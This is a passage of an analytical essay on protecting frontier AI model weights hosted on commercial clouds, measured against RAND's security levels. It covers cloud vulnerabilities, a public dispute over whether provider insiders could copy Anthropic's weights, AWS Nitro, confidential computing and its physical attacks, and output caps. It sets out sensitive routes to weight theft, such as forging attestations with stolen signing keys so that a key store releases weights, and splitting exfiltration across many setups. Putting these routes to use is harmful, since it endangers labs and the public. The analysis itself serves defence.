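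Network rules can stop some of these attacks, but not all. After ChaosDB, Microsoft recommended firewalls and private connections, which can stop a thief from using a stolen database key over the internet, but CosmosEscape bypassed such restrictions.

### The argument that the disclosure system is inadequate for AI

In these cases, customers depended on the provider to tell them what had gone wrong. In *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI*, a brief for the US think tank the Atlantic Council, Brackett (2026) argues that the whole system for finding, disclosing and fixing cloud flaws is inadequate for AI.

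Much of her evidence concerns the CVE system, which gives publicly known software flaws an identifying number. The system developed around products that customers patch themselves, and providers often issue no number for flaws they can fix themselves. The Cyber Safety Review Board asked providers to number every flaw. In 2024 Microsoft and Google agreed to number critical flaws, but each company decides which flaws are critical. The US government's catalog of flaws that attackers are known to have used also excludes any without a CVE number. In March 2026 the catalog listed 1,551 of the 339,010 flaws in the national database.

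Clouds often share components, so a flaw in one may exist in others. But each provider runs its own program for outside researchers, and nobody systematically checks for the same flaw across clouds. Brackett cites a July 2025 flaw that affected customers regardless of their provider. It was in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, software for running programs on the company's GPUs. The US government also dissolved the Board, which had investigated Storm-0558, in early 2025.

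She argues that AI raises the stakes because labs concentrate valuable weights in the cloud, and because the chip shortage may lead them to accept weaker security in return for faster access. AI also speeds up the search for flaws. Google's Project Zero reported 20 flaws that an AI agent had found and reproduced without human intervention, and Mozilla and Anthropic found 22 in the Firefox browser. Wiz also had help from an early version of its own AI researcher in finding CosmosEscape, which became public four months after her brief.

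Brackett wants Congress to restore the Board with subpoena power and enough staff, and the White House's cyber office to lead a shared system for data on cloud flaws. Her case is strongest on disclosure. Microsoft did issue a CVE for the Entra flaw, but told customers in its notice that they needed to take no action. The trade publication SecurityWeek criticized the notice for disguising a far greater threat. Her evidence on repair is weaker. She shows that discovery is speeding up and that the public databases are under strain, but gives no figures for how long providers take to fix the flaws researchers report. Microsoft blocked the three flaws described above in two or three days.

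### The argument for large providers

That speed is the main argument for a large cloud. When a provider fixes its shared software, every customer is protected at once. A lab that runs its own systems has to learn about each flaw, test the patch and install it, while attackers study the same announcement. A provider can also fix a flaw before announcing it, but this leaves customers unaware of the risk while it lasts. For eight months, Cosmos DB customers could not consider its weakness when deciding what to store there.

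Large providers also employ security teams that few labs could match, and they pay outsiders to look for mistakes. Google's program for cloud flaws paid about $3.6 million in a year, according to Brackett. RAND also counts the safeguards of modern platforms as a gain for the organizations that use them at the lower security levels.

Recent security problems at smaller companies support this. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) lists nine AI developer platforms that disclosed security incidents in October 2026, with three more added in early November. It describes a series of attacks by AI agents that led to large-scale theft of access to AI models. In August, *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) had criticized the security of newer clouds that specialize in renting out GPUs. A lab that left a large provider for one of these clouds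 could easily end up less secure. However, the October list does not establish that any attacker crossed from one customer's account into another's. One of the later additions, Brev, also belongs to NVIDIA, so having a large parent company does not guarantee security.

Choosing a large provider does not prevent these flaws either, since all four main cases happened at Microsoft. Central patching also starts only when someone reports a flaw or notices an attack, and noticing Storm-0558 took weeks. Even a two-day delay is too long for weights, because a thief can copy them in minutes and a later fix does not recover the copy.

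The value of central patching therefore depends on the attacker. RAND considers amateurs and lone professionals unlikely to find unknown flaws, so they mostly have to use public ones. A large provider patches those quickly, which makes it a good choice at SL1 and SL2. Criminal syndicates and states can often find their own flaws and attack before a patch exists.

### Consequences for claims of SL3 and SL4

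Provider flaws matter to a lab aiming at SL3, not only to one defending against spies, because small teams can find them. Mollema found the Entra flaw alone, two people found ChaosDB, and six signed the post on CosmosEscape. RAND's criminal syndicate is larger than any of these teams. However, these researchers are unusually good, and many equally skilled teams will search without finding anything comparable. SL3 requires only that a system can "likely" thwart such a group, so a lab can still claim it despite the possibility of a rare flaw.

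SL3 requires two independent layers, and the Entra flaw would have defeated the account boundary, the second organization and any key policy that relied on Entra logins at the same time. An assessor should therefore count controls that rely on the same login system as one layer. An outside key store with its own logins can still add a layer for stored weights, but not for weights in use. The gateway that limits how much data leaves the servers also runs in a cloud account, so an intruder with full administrative rights can remove it.

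The cases also weaken the argument that a lab on standard cloud can match the protection of a government region. The lab cannot reproduce the region's separate control plane, and the Entra flaw suggests that this separation matters against small, skilled teams as well as states. A lab making that argument should acknowledge this gap and show what it has done to narrow it, such as using an outside key store, copying its logs to another provider and setting alarms for new administrators.

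SL4 requires more, because its attackers have the resources to attack the provider itself. Storm-0558, a group active since about 2000, entered Microsoft's corporate network in 2021 through the laptop of an engineer whose company Microsoft had bought. It then looked for documents about Azure's management and login systems. Microsoft suspects that this intrusion led to the theft of the signing key but has no direct evidence. A group that has broken into a provider's network may never need to attack the lab's own accounts.

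An assessor of an SL4 claim should therefore assume that the attacker can forge any login the provider accepts, and ask who could still read the weights. Accounts, organizations and ordinary key policies would then offer no protection, because each relies on the login being genuine. A government region limits who can attempt the attack, but its own customers and anyone who steals its signing keys still can.

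## Whether the provider's own staff could take the weights

Unlike outside spies or criminals, a cloud provider's own staff don't have to break into the provider before attacking its customers from within. They install the servers, write the software that runs beneath customers' virtual machines and control who enters the building. In November 2025 a public dispute began over whether these staff could copy Anthropic's weights, and whether Anthropic had promised that they couldn't.

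### Habryka's argument

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, published his case on the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft's data centers would host its Claude models. He had sent the company an earlier version one or two months before. He started from the premise that weights are at most as secure as the company whose machines they run on, and argued in four steps:

1. Anthropic had committed itself to resisting "corporate espionage teams", which would include any that Amazon, Google or Microsoft had.
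2. Claude's weights run in many of these companies' ordinary data centers. Habryka inferred this from the wide range of cloud regions that offer Claude.
3. A team with a senior executive's backing could get almost unlimited physical access to a machine that holds the weights. Its members could alter the access logs, for example, or direct a new Claude server to a machine they had prepared.
4. A competent team with that much access could read the weights from the machine without much difficulty.

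He concluded that Anthropic was probably violating its own policy. He objected that the company had promised a protection it did not have, which made him doubt that the policy constrained anything, but he didn't call its security reckless. In a postscript he added, with less confidence, that Microsoft's data centers were known to be less secure than Amazon's or Google's, so a wider set of attackers might succeed there.

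### What Anthropic had promised

In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect on May 14, 2025, Anthropic says it will be "highly protected" against most attackers who try to steal the weights of ASL-3 models. These include organized criminals, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and "internal employees". The policy excludes states that target Anthropic specifically, and about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks from unknown flaws.

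The May version also put all "sophisticated insiders" out of scope. The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic explained that the dangers behind ASL-3 mostly don't depend on an insider stealing the weights. For weapons, it worried about many people using an unguarded model, and it considered a jailbreak more likely to cause that than a theft. It added that few employees could steal a model.

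Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied to Habryka that the company extends its ASL-3 protections to every environment where its models run, including clouds, and had made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss specific partnerships. Habryka then asked whether this meant that no provider could extract the weights, even with a senior executive's support. According to Habryka, Clinton answered briefly that the May update dealt with the concern. Taken together, Clinton's answers mean that clouds get the same protections as other environments, but that those protections don't have to stop such an attacker. He did not claim in either answer that a provider would fail to extract the weights.

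Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, also said that the update put Habryka's scenario out of scope. He read "insider" broadly, as the US government's cybersecurity agency does, to include anyone with authorized access, regardless of employer. Habryka replied that everyone he had asked took the word to mean Anthropic's own staff. He estimated that the broad reading would exempt 2,000 to 3,000 people, rather than the 50 to 100 he had expected. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorized access to the weights.

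The policy's text supports Habryka. It defines a sophisticated insider in a footnote to the words "internal employees", and the explanation of the May change refers to a small number of "employees". Karnofsky's best evidence is that the definition depends on access to "systems that process model weights" and doesn't mention an employer. But that wording covers anyone who can get to the machines. Karnofsky acknowledged that he had been thinking of a smaller group, the people authorized to access the weights, and that he wasn't sure why the policy said something different.

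He later wrote that he counted partner employees with physical access to the machines, but no authorized access to the weights, among the attackers Anthropic must resist. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, though he said the judgment wasn't his to make and he didn't know all the details. On this reading, the policy covers many of the people Habryka worried about, and the disagreement is about whether they could take the weights. Anthropic has published newer policies since, but any lab that rents its machines still has to determine whether the provider's staff could do this.

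### Whether a provider would try

Habryka thought an attempt was unlikely. He gave about a 50 percent chance that at least one of the three providers had an espionage team capable of the theft, and about a 6 percent chance that any of them would think such a theft worth attempting within the following year. Karnofsky doubted that such teams existed, or that executives would approve such a theft while AI was only as capable as it was then.

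The entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that getting caught would cost Microsoft far more than it could gain, and would send executives to prison. Habryka answered that Volkswagen's managers cheated on emissions tests for a smaller gain. He also sketched a case in which theft might pay. If 30 percent of Microsoft's share price depends on having the best model, and stealing a rival's weights makes that 10 percentage points more likely, the expected gain is 3 percent of the company's value (0.3 × 0.1). If the chance of getting caught is 10 percent, the theft pays unless discovery would cost the company more than 30 percent of its value.

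That arithmetic ignores who bears the risk. The executives who ordered the theft would face the prison sentences, while most of the gain would go to shareholders. The theft would also be hard to keep secret, because the company would gain from the weights only if its researchers studied them or its products used them, and anyone involved in that work could talk.

A criminal syndicate that can't corrupt anyone at the lab can try to bribe a technician at the provider, who can act without an executive's approval. A designer should therefore ask first what one dishonest employee of the provider could do, and then what a team with the company's backing could do, because the technology limits the two differently.

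### What AWS's Nitro System prevents

One commenter defended the providers by citing the Nitro System, the hardware and software beneath all of AWS's modern virtual servers, as an example of what any competent provider does. Liguori, a senior AWS engineer, describes how it works in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*. He writes that most commercial virtualization software gives an administrator full access to the machine, and so to its customers' data, but that Nitro has no such administrator. Nobody at AWS can log in to the physical server or read the memory of a customer's virtual machine. Staff doing maintenance send commands from a short, fixed list, and none of those commands gives access to customer data.

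AWS hired the British security consultancy NCC Group to check this. NCC Group found no gaps in the design that would undermine AWS's claims, which come to seven in all:

- No employee can log in to the host.
- No administrative command can reach customer content there.
- No employee has a way to read what customers keep on the server's own disks or on encrypted network disks.
- No employee has a way to read encrypted data crossing the network.
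- Every administrative command requires authorization.
- Every administrative command leaves a log entry.
- The host runs only tested and signed software from an automated deployment service, so no employee can put code on it directly.

These are strong protections against a bribed technician, who could not copy the weights from his desk and would leave a record if he tried to misuse a maintenance command. AWS also promises no operator access in its service terms, so a customer would have a legal claim if AWS broke that promise.

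The review covered less than the commenter implies. NCC Group reviewed the system's architecture in the last quarter of 2022, focusing on particular claims about its administrative commands (Redford, 2023, *Public Report*). An architecture review can show that a design would keep operators out if AWS built and ran it as described, but not that a particular server in Virginia matches the design today. NCC Group's review also took place before AWS offered servers with Nvidia's H100, the first Nvidia GPU to support confidential computing.

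The seven claims are about commands, logins, stored data and network traffic. None concerns someone who opens the server and attaches equipment to it. Habryka's scenario starts with physical access, so the review does not test the scenario's most important step.

Nitro also restricts individual AWS employees more than it restricts the company. The host accepts only signed software, but AWS writes that software, holds the signing keys, and can update a host in the background while customers' servers keep running. One engineer can't slip in a version that copies memory, but a group that included the engineers who write the software, its reviewers and the people who control the signing keys might be able to. That group would have to be large and would leave traces in several systems, so the attack would be risky, though the design does not rule it out.

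The commenter's claim that other competent providers do the same also has less evidence behind it than his claim about AWS. NCC Group examined only AWS, and the Cyber Safety Review Board's findings about Microsoft's security culture are a reason not to assume that other providers have the same controls.

### Confidential computing on the main processor

A lab that doesn't want to rely on the provider's rules for its own staff can ask for confidential computing, in which the chip itself keeps the machine's operator out. Without it, a provider can generally read whatever its customers' servers hold in memory. Cohere's *Security Model*, which describes an encrypted service from the AI company, says this of infrastructure providers in general, and *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on serving models privately, says it of virtual machines in a public cloud. AWS built Nitro to address this problem, but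 customers mostly have to rely on AWS's own assurances that it does.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) is the fullest account of how a lab would use the technology to protect weights. Pattern Labs is an AI security company, and one of the authors of RAND's report on model weights worked there. According to the paper, a trusted execution environment, the protected area that RAND wants at SL4, has three properties:

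- Other programs can't read its memory, and neither can the operating system or the software that divides the machine among customers. The processor typically encrypts this memory.
- Debugging tools, which normally let an engineer pause a program and inspect its data, don't work inside it.
- It can produce an attestation, a signed document that shows what software it is running.

Attestation lets the lab check what software is running in the protected area. The hardware uses a built-in key to sign a document identifying that software, and the lab releases the decryption key for the weights only to a machine running approved software. The provider's staff can still move the encrypted files, but they never hold the decryption key.

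The lab also has to know what the approved software does. If the provider builds it, the provider could add a function that sends out the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the lab and the provider each compile the same published code, using a process that always produces the same output, and compare the results. The lab must also withdraw approval from old versions. Otherwise an attacker could start a retired version with a known flaw, receive the key, and use the flaw to get the weights out.

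The value of an attestation depends on who signs it. Intel and AMD make the keys for their own processors, so a cloud company can't easily forge their signatures. AWS signs Nitro attestations itself. They are good evidence that an outside thief or a single dishonest employee hasn't tampered with the system, but they add little assurance that AWS as a company hasn't, because AWS could sign a false attestation.

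The same problem affects the key service. AWS says that none of its operators can view a customer's readable key. But Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that the provider "essentially has access" to a key service it hosts, both over the network and physically, and could bypass the policies to decrypt the weights. AWS is describing individual operators, while the paper treats the whole company as a possible attacker. A lab that shares this concern has to run its own key store. For especially dangerous models, the paper suggests keeping that store offline except when a server needs to load the weights, which also gives a thief fewer chances to use it.

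### Extending the protection to GPUs

Large models do most of their calculations on GPUs or other accelerators, which are separate chips. If the protection stops at the main processor, the weights leave it in readable form as soon as the model loads. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe several ways to include the accelerator:

| Arrangement | Path of the weights | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The accelerator decrypts the weights itself | Encrypted until they are inside the accelerator | The accelerator needs its own protected area and attestation |
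| The processor decrypts them, then encrypts them again for the accelerator | Readable inside two protected areas, encrypted between them | Both chips have to be sound |
| The processor sends them to an ordinary accelerator that only it may use | Readable on the connection between the chips | Someone who can tap the connection may read them, and the accelerator needs other safeguards against snooping |

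Nvidia's H100 has a protected area of its own. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) describes an exploratory system at Stanford that used confidential Nvidia GPUs to hide a user's chats from the company running the model. This is evidence that the parts work together, although the researchers wanted to protect the user's data rather than the weights.

A frontier lab has a harder job because its largest models are spread over many accelerators, which constantly exchange intermediate results, and sometimes pieces of the weights, over fast links. The paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic treats the accelerator as a single device and does not cover the security of those links. It also covers only inference, so training would need a separate design.

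The lab's choice of chips also matters. In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, elsiejang1 writes that Anthropic trains and runs models on Nvidia GPUs, Google's TPUs and two of Amazon's own chips, and that TPUs do not yet support confidential computing. A lab with that mix could protect its weights on some machines and still have readable copies on others. Under RAND's rule on copies, the least protected chips would determine the lab's security level.

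Another participant in the dispute assumed that Claude's weights already run inside a protected area, with keys released only as needed. Anthropic's public statements don't support that. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, which introduced the paper, says the company is "researching and building" the technology and lists the security of weights among its aims. Habryka took the paper as a sign that the data centers Anthropic uses did not yet meet its recommendations. That is a fair inference about mid-2025 but not proof, since a lab may publish general advice without describing its own systems. The undated forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* gives about a 70 percent chance that OpenAI and Anthropic will both launch such services by mid-2027.

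### Attacks by people who can touch the machine

In 2025 researchers published three attacks that defeat confidential computing on common server processors. All three require physical access to the machine.

The first two, Wiretap and Battering RAM, targeted Intel's older SGX technology on its third-generation Xeon server processors. The third, TEE.fail, followed a few weeks later, in October 2025, and worked on newer machines. The Hacker News (2025) reports that researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's current protected areas on fully updated machines. In some cases these included the keys that sign attestations. With the stolen signing keys, the researchers could also undermine confidential computing on Nvidia's GPUs, making an AI program appear protected when it was not. *TEE.fail* (Chuang,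 Seto and colleagues, 2026) presented the work again the following year and links it to the industry's move from protecting small programs on PC-type hardware to protecting whole virtual machines on servers.

Neither chipmaker accepted the attack as something its product should stop. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the company still considers physical attacks of this type out of scope, and lists the three recent generations of its server processors that the researchers had now attacked. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company does not plan any mitigation because it also considers such attacks out of scope.

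The chipmakers rely on the building that houses the machines to stop physical attacks. This is reasonable for most customers, who fear hackers and careless administrators working through software and trust the provider to keep strangers away from the hardware. It does not help a lab that distrusts the provider, because the provider controls the building.

A stolen signing key would be especially useful to the team in Habryka's scenario, in which insiders direct a new Claude server to a machine they have prepared. If the lab uses confidential computing, that machine must first prove that it is genuine, and the proof should expose any tampering. With a signing key taken from another machine of the same type, the team could forge the proof. The lab's key store would then release the decryption key for the weights, and its log would show an ordinary model load. The insiders could take their time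 stealing the signing key from a machine that no customer was using. A lab can make this harder by accepting only chips it has registered in advance, but on a cloud it usually depends on the provider to identify them.

The researchers reported these results for Intel, AMD and Nvidia, and did not report breaking Nitro. This should offer little reassurance to a lab on AWS, because AWS's published claims about Nitro are about what its operators can do through software.

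The attacks broadly support Habryka's fourth step, that a mildly sophisticated team with unlimited access to a typical rack could get the weights in readable form. Academic teams with cheap equipment have since defeated stronger protections than those he assumed, but on machines they controlled. Nobody has publicly shown the theft of a frontier model's weights from a working data center, where guards, cameras and colleagues would be in the way.

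### RAND's conditions at SL4

RAND asks for confidential computing at SL4. Its experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was the next strategic step for protecting weights, and thought it feasible in the near term. RAND sets three conditions: the key to the weights never leaves the protected area, only audited code runs there, and the area resists physical attack.

A lab can do its own work on the key and the code, but it can't protect a chip from physical attack with software. RAND noted in 2024 that the GPU versions of confidential computing then available had no such protection. TEE.fail showed that the protection in the CPU versions is also inadequate, and Intel and AMD have given no sign in their responses that they will change the existing chips.

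SL4 is supposed to stop most standard operations by intelligence agencies, which can recruit a technician at a cloud company. RAND asks for confidential computing only "when available", and a lab could argue that a version with physical protection isn't available yet. That might excuse the missing measure, but until better chips exist, the lab would still have to keep untrusted people away from the machines by other means. On a standard cloud, it would be relying on the provider to do so.

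Confidential computing is worth having despite its present weaknesses, because it closes off the software routes. A dishonest engineer who could have read memory remotely now has to enter a data center, find the right machine and open it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote the industry group that defines confidential computing as aiming only to reduce the operator's access until an attack is no longer "economically or logically viable". Frontier weights are worth far more than most data in a cloud, so an attack that makes no sense against a bank's records may still be worthwhile against the weights.

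### What SL3 asks of the building

RAND considers physical access well before SL4. At SL2 it says outright that a standard cloud provider's data centers meet its requirement for guards and restricted entry. It gives no such assurance at SL3, where the rules become stricter and several of them fall to the provider:

| SL3 requirement | Who does it on a standard cloud | What the lab can check |
|---|---|---|
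| No third-party service has access to the weights | The lab, by choosing its services, and the provider, on the host beneath | Its own settings and, with attestation, the software its servers run; not who can touch them |
| Two locked entrances or staffed checkpoints on every route to the machines | The provider | Reports by outside auditors |
| Guarding by the lab itself or a high-end security firm, and not by the building's owner | The provider, or a landlord it rents from | What the contract says about who guards the site |
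| Frequent sweeps for intruders, for example hourly | The provider | Written assurances, or records if the contract grants them |
| Routine, meticulous sweeps for unauthorized devices, for example monthly | The provider | The same |
| Suppliers that could reach sensitive material are as secure as the lab | The provider, across its whole security program | Certifications and commissioned reviews, such as NCC Group's |

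The first requirement matters most when the provider runs the model. Cloud companies offer models to their own customers through services such as Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, and if the provider's software loads the weights there, a third-party service clearly has access to them. A lab can avoid this by running its own servers on rented machines, or by supplying encrypted weights to a protected area whose software it has checked. Even then, the provider controls the host, and an assessor has to decide whether the possibility of access counts as access. Since RAND allows cloud storage at SL3, it probably meant the permissions granted in normal operation, not any access a technician with tools might gain.

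Read literally, RAND's guarding requirement would rule out every standard cloud data center in which the provider owns the building and runs its security. RAND was probably thinking of an ordinary landlord, whose lobby guard has little reason to care about one tenant's servers. A large provider's security is closer to the high-end professional service that RAND accepts, and a lab can reasonably claim that it gives equivalent protection against burglars and criminal gangs. That claim fails if the provider is the suspect, because the guards work for the executives who, in Habryka's scenario, have ordered the theft.

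The sweeps for devices matter most after TEE.fail, since a careful search is the obvious way to find equipment that someone has attached to a server. But a monthly search could leave a device in place for up to a month, and a thief who gets the weights in readable form needs far less time. The search also protects the lab from the provider only if the searchers don't report to the provider. A lab could ask to send its own inspectors or an outside firm, but a company that rents space to many customers has good reason to refuse, because every visitor is a risk to its other customers.

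Habryka thought it unlikely that Anthropic had access to the cameras or to tamper-proof entry logs for the machines that run Claude. He argued that even with such access, Anthropic could hardly confirm that the cameras were pointing at the right machines. Attestation doesn't solve this, because it identifies a chip and the software on it but not the room the chip is in or what someone has connected to it. The lab can verify much of what happens inside its own servers, but for the building it has to rely on contracts, auditors and the provider's concern for its reputation.

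### Which provider insiders an SL3 claim can cover

RAND's third class of attacker includes industrial spies and insiders with significant access. RAND describes these insiders mainly as a company's own employees, but its rule on suppliers extends to the provider's staff, so a lab can't claim SL3 while ignoring them.

A lab on AWS can make a good case that an AWS employee acting alone couldn't take its weights. Nitro's limits block the ways the employee could read memory or disks through software, so they would have to physically open the right server without colleagues noticing. A lab on another cloud needs to show that its provider has comparable limits. It should ask for an independent review that is more recent than NCC Group's and covers AI servers and physical access.

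A team at the provider with executive backing is a stronger attacker than RAND's third class, because it would combine an insider's access with a large company's skills and money. None of RAND's classes describes it exactly, and SL3 does not clearly require a lab to stop it. The lab may decide, as Anthropic's staff did, that such a theft is too improbable to plan for at this level. It should then state separately for the provider's technicians, engineers and executives whether its protections are meant to stop them. An Anthropic employee and a critic of the company could not agree on whom Anthropic's term "insider" covered.

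## What SL4 and SL5 require beyond standard commercial cloud

At SL3, a lab on a commercial cloud can still argue that its settings, contracts and choice of servers provide equivalent protection. RAND suspects that the isolation it wants for the weights at SL4 is "not feasible with standard service from cloud providers", though a lab might get it through "a more boutique service". RAND doesn't describe such a service, so a designer has to infer its requirements from the SL4 clauses.

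### A separate room that third parties may not enter

From SL4 upward, weights may exist only in what RAND calls protected setups, which are physically separate from the outside world except for a few defined connections. The lab chooses where to draw the boundary. The rules apply to every cable leaving a server if the boundary surrounds only that server, but just to the cables leaving the building if it surrounds a whole data center.

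The boundary has to enclose at least one complete running copy of the model. When a model is too large for one server, the servers that share it constantly exchange data, and applying the SL4 limits on output to those links would make them too slow. For training, the boundary has to enclose the entire cluster.

Standard commercial cloud does not give a lab's hardware the separate room that RAND requires. RAND wants protection against the simplest ways of eavesdropping on the signals that equipment gives off, a field known by the US government code name TEMPEST. Machines that hold weights may not share a room with untrusted devices, stand in view of a window, or sit near a thin wall with an untrusted space behind it. RAND concludes that no cloud service is secure enough without "at least a separate room for the organization's hardware". A lab that rents whole servers on a shared floor can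 meet SL3's device clause but not this requirement. A lab in a government region such as GovCloud also fails to meet it unless the provider sets a room aside.

Guards and electronic systems must cover every route to the setup, so that even two people acting together can't get in without further approval. Nobody may bring a phone, laptop or USB stick near it. The lab also strips the machines of cameras, speakers and wireless parts, and removes their USB ports or fills them with epoxy.

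RAND's personnel rules also bar third parties from ever having access to the weights or the protected setup. Read literally, this stops a provider's technician from replacing a failed part. A boutique service could still comply if the provider ran the building, power and cooling while the lab's own employees did all the work inside the room. A lab might instead argue that a technician under constant escort has no "access" in RAND's sense, but that argument depends on the escort's ability to recognize a device that doesn't belong in a server.

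### Gateways and logs that software cannot change

At these levels, RAND does not trust software assurances or general-purpose hardware at the points most critical to security. Every connection between the protected setup and the outside must pass through a specialized device that can't run arbitrary code. RAND suggests either a field-programmable gate array (a chip whose circuits the lab configures for one job) or a chip manufactured for that job alone. The device should have few features and accept only simple requests to run the model or, if necessary, to train it.

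An ordinary server can't fill this role, because an attacker who exploits a flaw in its software can run their own program on it and send out any data they choose. The gateway that a lab can build for SL3, a small virtual server that counts bytes, has this weakness.

The provider's own connections are a bigger obstacle. Its control plane has to exchange messages with the physical machines that host rented servers in order to start, monitor and update those servers. These links also cross the boundary, so they would need the same simple gateways and would count toward the same output limit. The lab can't install a gateway on a link it doesn't control, and the standard service isn't designed to work through such a gateway.

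Logs also need hardware protection. RAND's example is a data diode, a device that lets data pass in only one direction, which sends the logs to a network with no other connections. The diode lets new entries in but gives no one a way to change existing ones. AWS's Object Lock can serve for the permanent logs at SL2, but it would not qualify here because it prevents changes through software.

A diode does not limit how much data passes through it. A thief who controls a server could write pieces of the weights into the server's log entries, so the lab must either count log traffic toward the output limit or guard the log network as part of the setup.

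RAND wants the monitoring system to raise an alert about any communication that doesn't match one of a small number of known behaviors. Changes to the code around the weights must also take effect only after a delay, such as 24 hours, so that an attacker who has taken over two employees' laptops can't propose and approve a malicious change that takes effect overnight.

### The output limit for a 1 TB model

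SL3's example of a cap, 1 percent of the weights a year, covers only one of several ways of working with the model. At SL4 a cap covers every continuous connection out of the protected setup, and hardware has to enforce it. RAND's example is 5 percent a year. For a 1 TB model, that comes to:

```
5% of 1 TB                     =  50 GB a year
50 GB / 31,536,000 seconds     =  about 1,585 bytes a second
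1,585 bytes x 8                =  about 12.7 kilobits a second
1,585 bytes / 4 per token      =  about 400 tokens a second
```

RAND suggests enforcing the limit with cables of limited bandwidth. A 9,600-bit-per-second serial line would work, since it can carry only about 30 GB a year. The slowest private line AWS offers is about 4,000 times too fast to enforce the limit this way.

If each reader receives 40 tokens a second, one protected setup can serve ten readers at a time. It can serve more if the model's reasoning stays inside the setup, because then only the visible answer counts toward the limit on outgoing data. The lab can also send each token as a number from a fixed list. With 200,000 possible tokens, each number takes 18 bits, which raises the rate to about 700 tokens a second. A one-megabyte image, however, would take more than ten minutes to send.

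A lab can serve the public under this cap only because RAND applies it to each protected setup and allows a lab to have many. Take a service that gives 100 million answers a day at 2 KB each. It sends out 73 TB a year, so it would need 1,460 setups. A large lab may well run that many copies of a model already. But the more setups there are, the less the cap protects against an attacker who controls all of them and takes a different piece of the weights from each:

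| Protected setups | Total output | Time to take 1 TB | Time to take a 100 GB compressed copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 tokens a second | 20 years | 2 years |
| 20 | 8,000 tokens a second | 1 year | 5 weeks |
| 1,000 | 400,000 tokens a second | 7 days | 18 hours |

The last column uses the tenfold discount that RAND recommends when a lab sets the SL3 cap. One flaw could open all 1,000 setups to a thief, because they would probably all have the same gateway and run the same software. The thief would also have to avoid detection. If he used the full output, customers would get no answers, and the lab would notice within minutes. If he used a tenth of it, he would need about a week to steal the compressed copy, and his traffic would have to pass as ordinary answers in a monitoring system built to flag anything unfamiliar.

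RAND says choosing the right percentage needs more research. An assessor should ask for the total across all setups as well as the figure for each, because a lab can meet the clause as written while its setups together release the equivalent of 50 models a year.

For training, the cap is much more restrictive. If the protected setup is a whole training site, the site can send out only 50 GB a year, and sending the finished model out over the network would take 20 years. The lab would have to carry it out on encrypted disks instead, under the approvals that SL3 already requires for copying weights. The cap allows this because it covers only continuous connections.

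### SL5: an isolated network or a sealed device

RAND gives a lab two ways to hold weights at SL5. The first is a completely isolated network, which RAND expects to be used for training and for research that needs direct access to the weights. Information rarely leaves the network, and several people must review and approve each removal. The information is encrypted and carried out on easily destroyed media, such as optical discs, each able to hold no more than a hundredth of the weights. The total leaving by all routes may not exceed 50 GB a month.

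For a 1 TB model, that ceiling is looser than the SL4 cap because it allows 600 GB a year, or 60 percent of the weights. It would fall to 5 percent only for a 12 TB model. SL4's cap still applies to any wired connection, because the levels are cumulative. For material that people carry out, the reviewers provide most of the protection. A thief who wanted a 100 GB compressed copy would have to get ten 10 GB discs past them over two months.

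The second way is for production, where the model has to answer requests from outside. RAND proposes a new kind of hardware security module (HSM) that would hold the weights themselves, not just a key. It would run or fine-tune the model inside a sealed enclosure and have no function that could output the weights. Its circuits would enforce these limits, so an attacker couldn't remove them even with validly signed malicious code. The lab would load the weights onto these devices inside the isolated network, and no other storage holding the full model could leave that network.

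RAND compares the idea to how certificate authorities, which vouch for websites' identities, protect their most important keys. The whole internet relies on those keys, yet nobody can extract them. A model is far larger than a key, though, and running one for the public would take many devices that exchange data quickly. RAND knew of no existing version. It left open how devices should copy weights to one another, how much freedom to allow in fine-tuning, and how to stop someone from reconstructing the weights from the model's outputs.

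The benchmark requires an enclosure that conforms to "FIPS 140-3 Security Level 6", but the standard has only four levels. RAND may have meant Level 4, the highest, which requires a device to detect attempts to break into it and respond by erasing its secrets. An assessor can't certify anything to Level 6 and should treat Level 4 as the minimum RAND could have intended. RAND adds that conformity may not be enough and advises labs to consult national security agencies.

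Other requirements apply the same approach to staff and components. Armed guards protect the site, and nobody works on the system alone. Inspectors check every device frequently, perhaps weekly, for drill holes and swapped cables. Engineers prove mathematically that the most important hardware behaves as designed. The lab writes its own software or gets it from an exceptionally reliable source. If the service fails, it stays down until staff can repair it without breaking a security rule.

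RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". It did not believe that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, and several of the measures it listed for SL5 did not yet exist. RAND had excluded ideas that needed new research from the list, so the remaining work was mostly development, probably with help from the national security community.

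### The SL5 Task Force's draft standard

The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, is trying to organize that work. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the Institute for Security and Technology, the US think tank that hosts the group, says current best practice at frontier labs does not reach SL5. The group aims to make it possible by 2028 or 2029 for US labs to put SL5 in place within three to six months of deciding to.

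Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) in March. It is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US standards agency's general catalog of security controls. For each control it includes, the draft repeats NIST's text and adds instructions for an AI lab. The web edition, updated on June 4, contains 43 controls in ten families. They cover only what a lab must plan years ahead, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. The acknowledgments include OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, with a note that the people listed don't necessarily endorse everything in the draft.

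The draft has a particular customer in mind: a lab close to automating its own research, whose model is worth more at work inside the company than in a public product. Its secure network therefore has no public-facing systems at all, which avoids the conflict between an output cap and millions of users. The layout has two layers:

```
Internet and outside suppliers
   |
   |   no network connection; incoming data waits in a
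   |   separate staging area until it passes screening
   |
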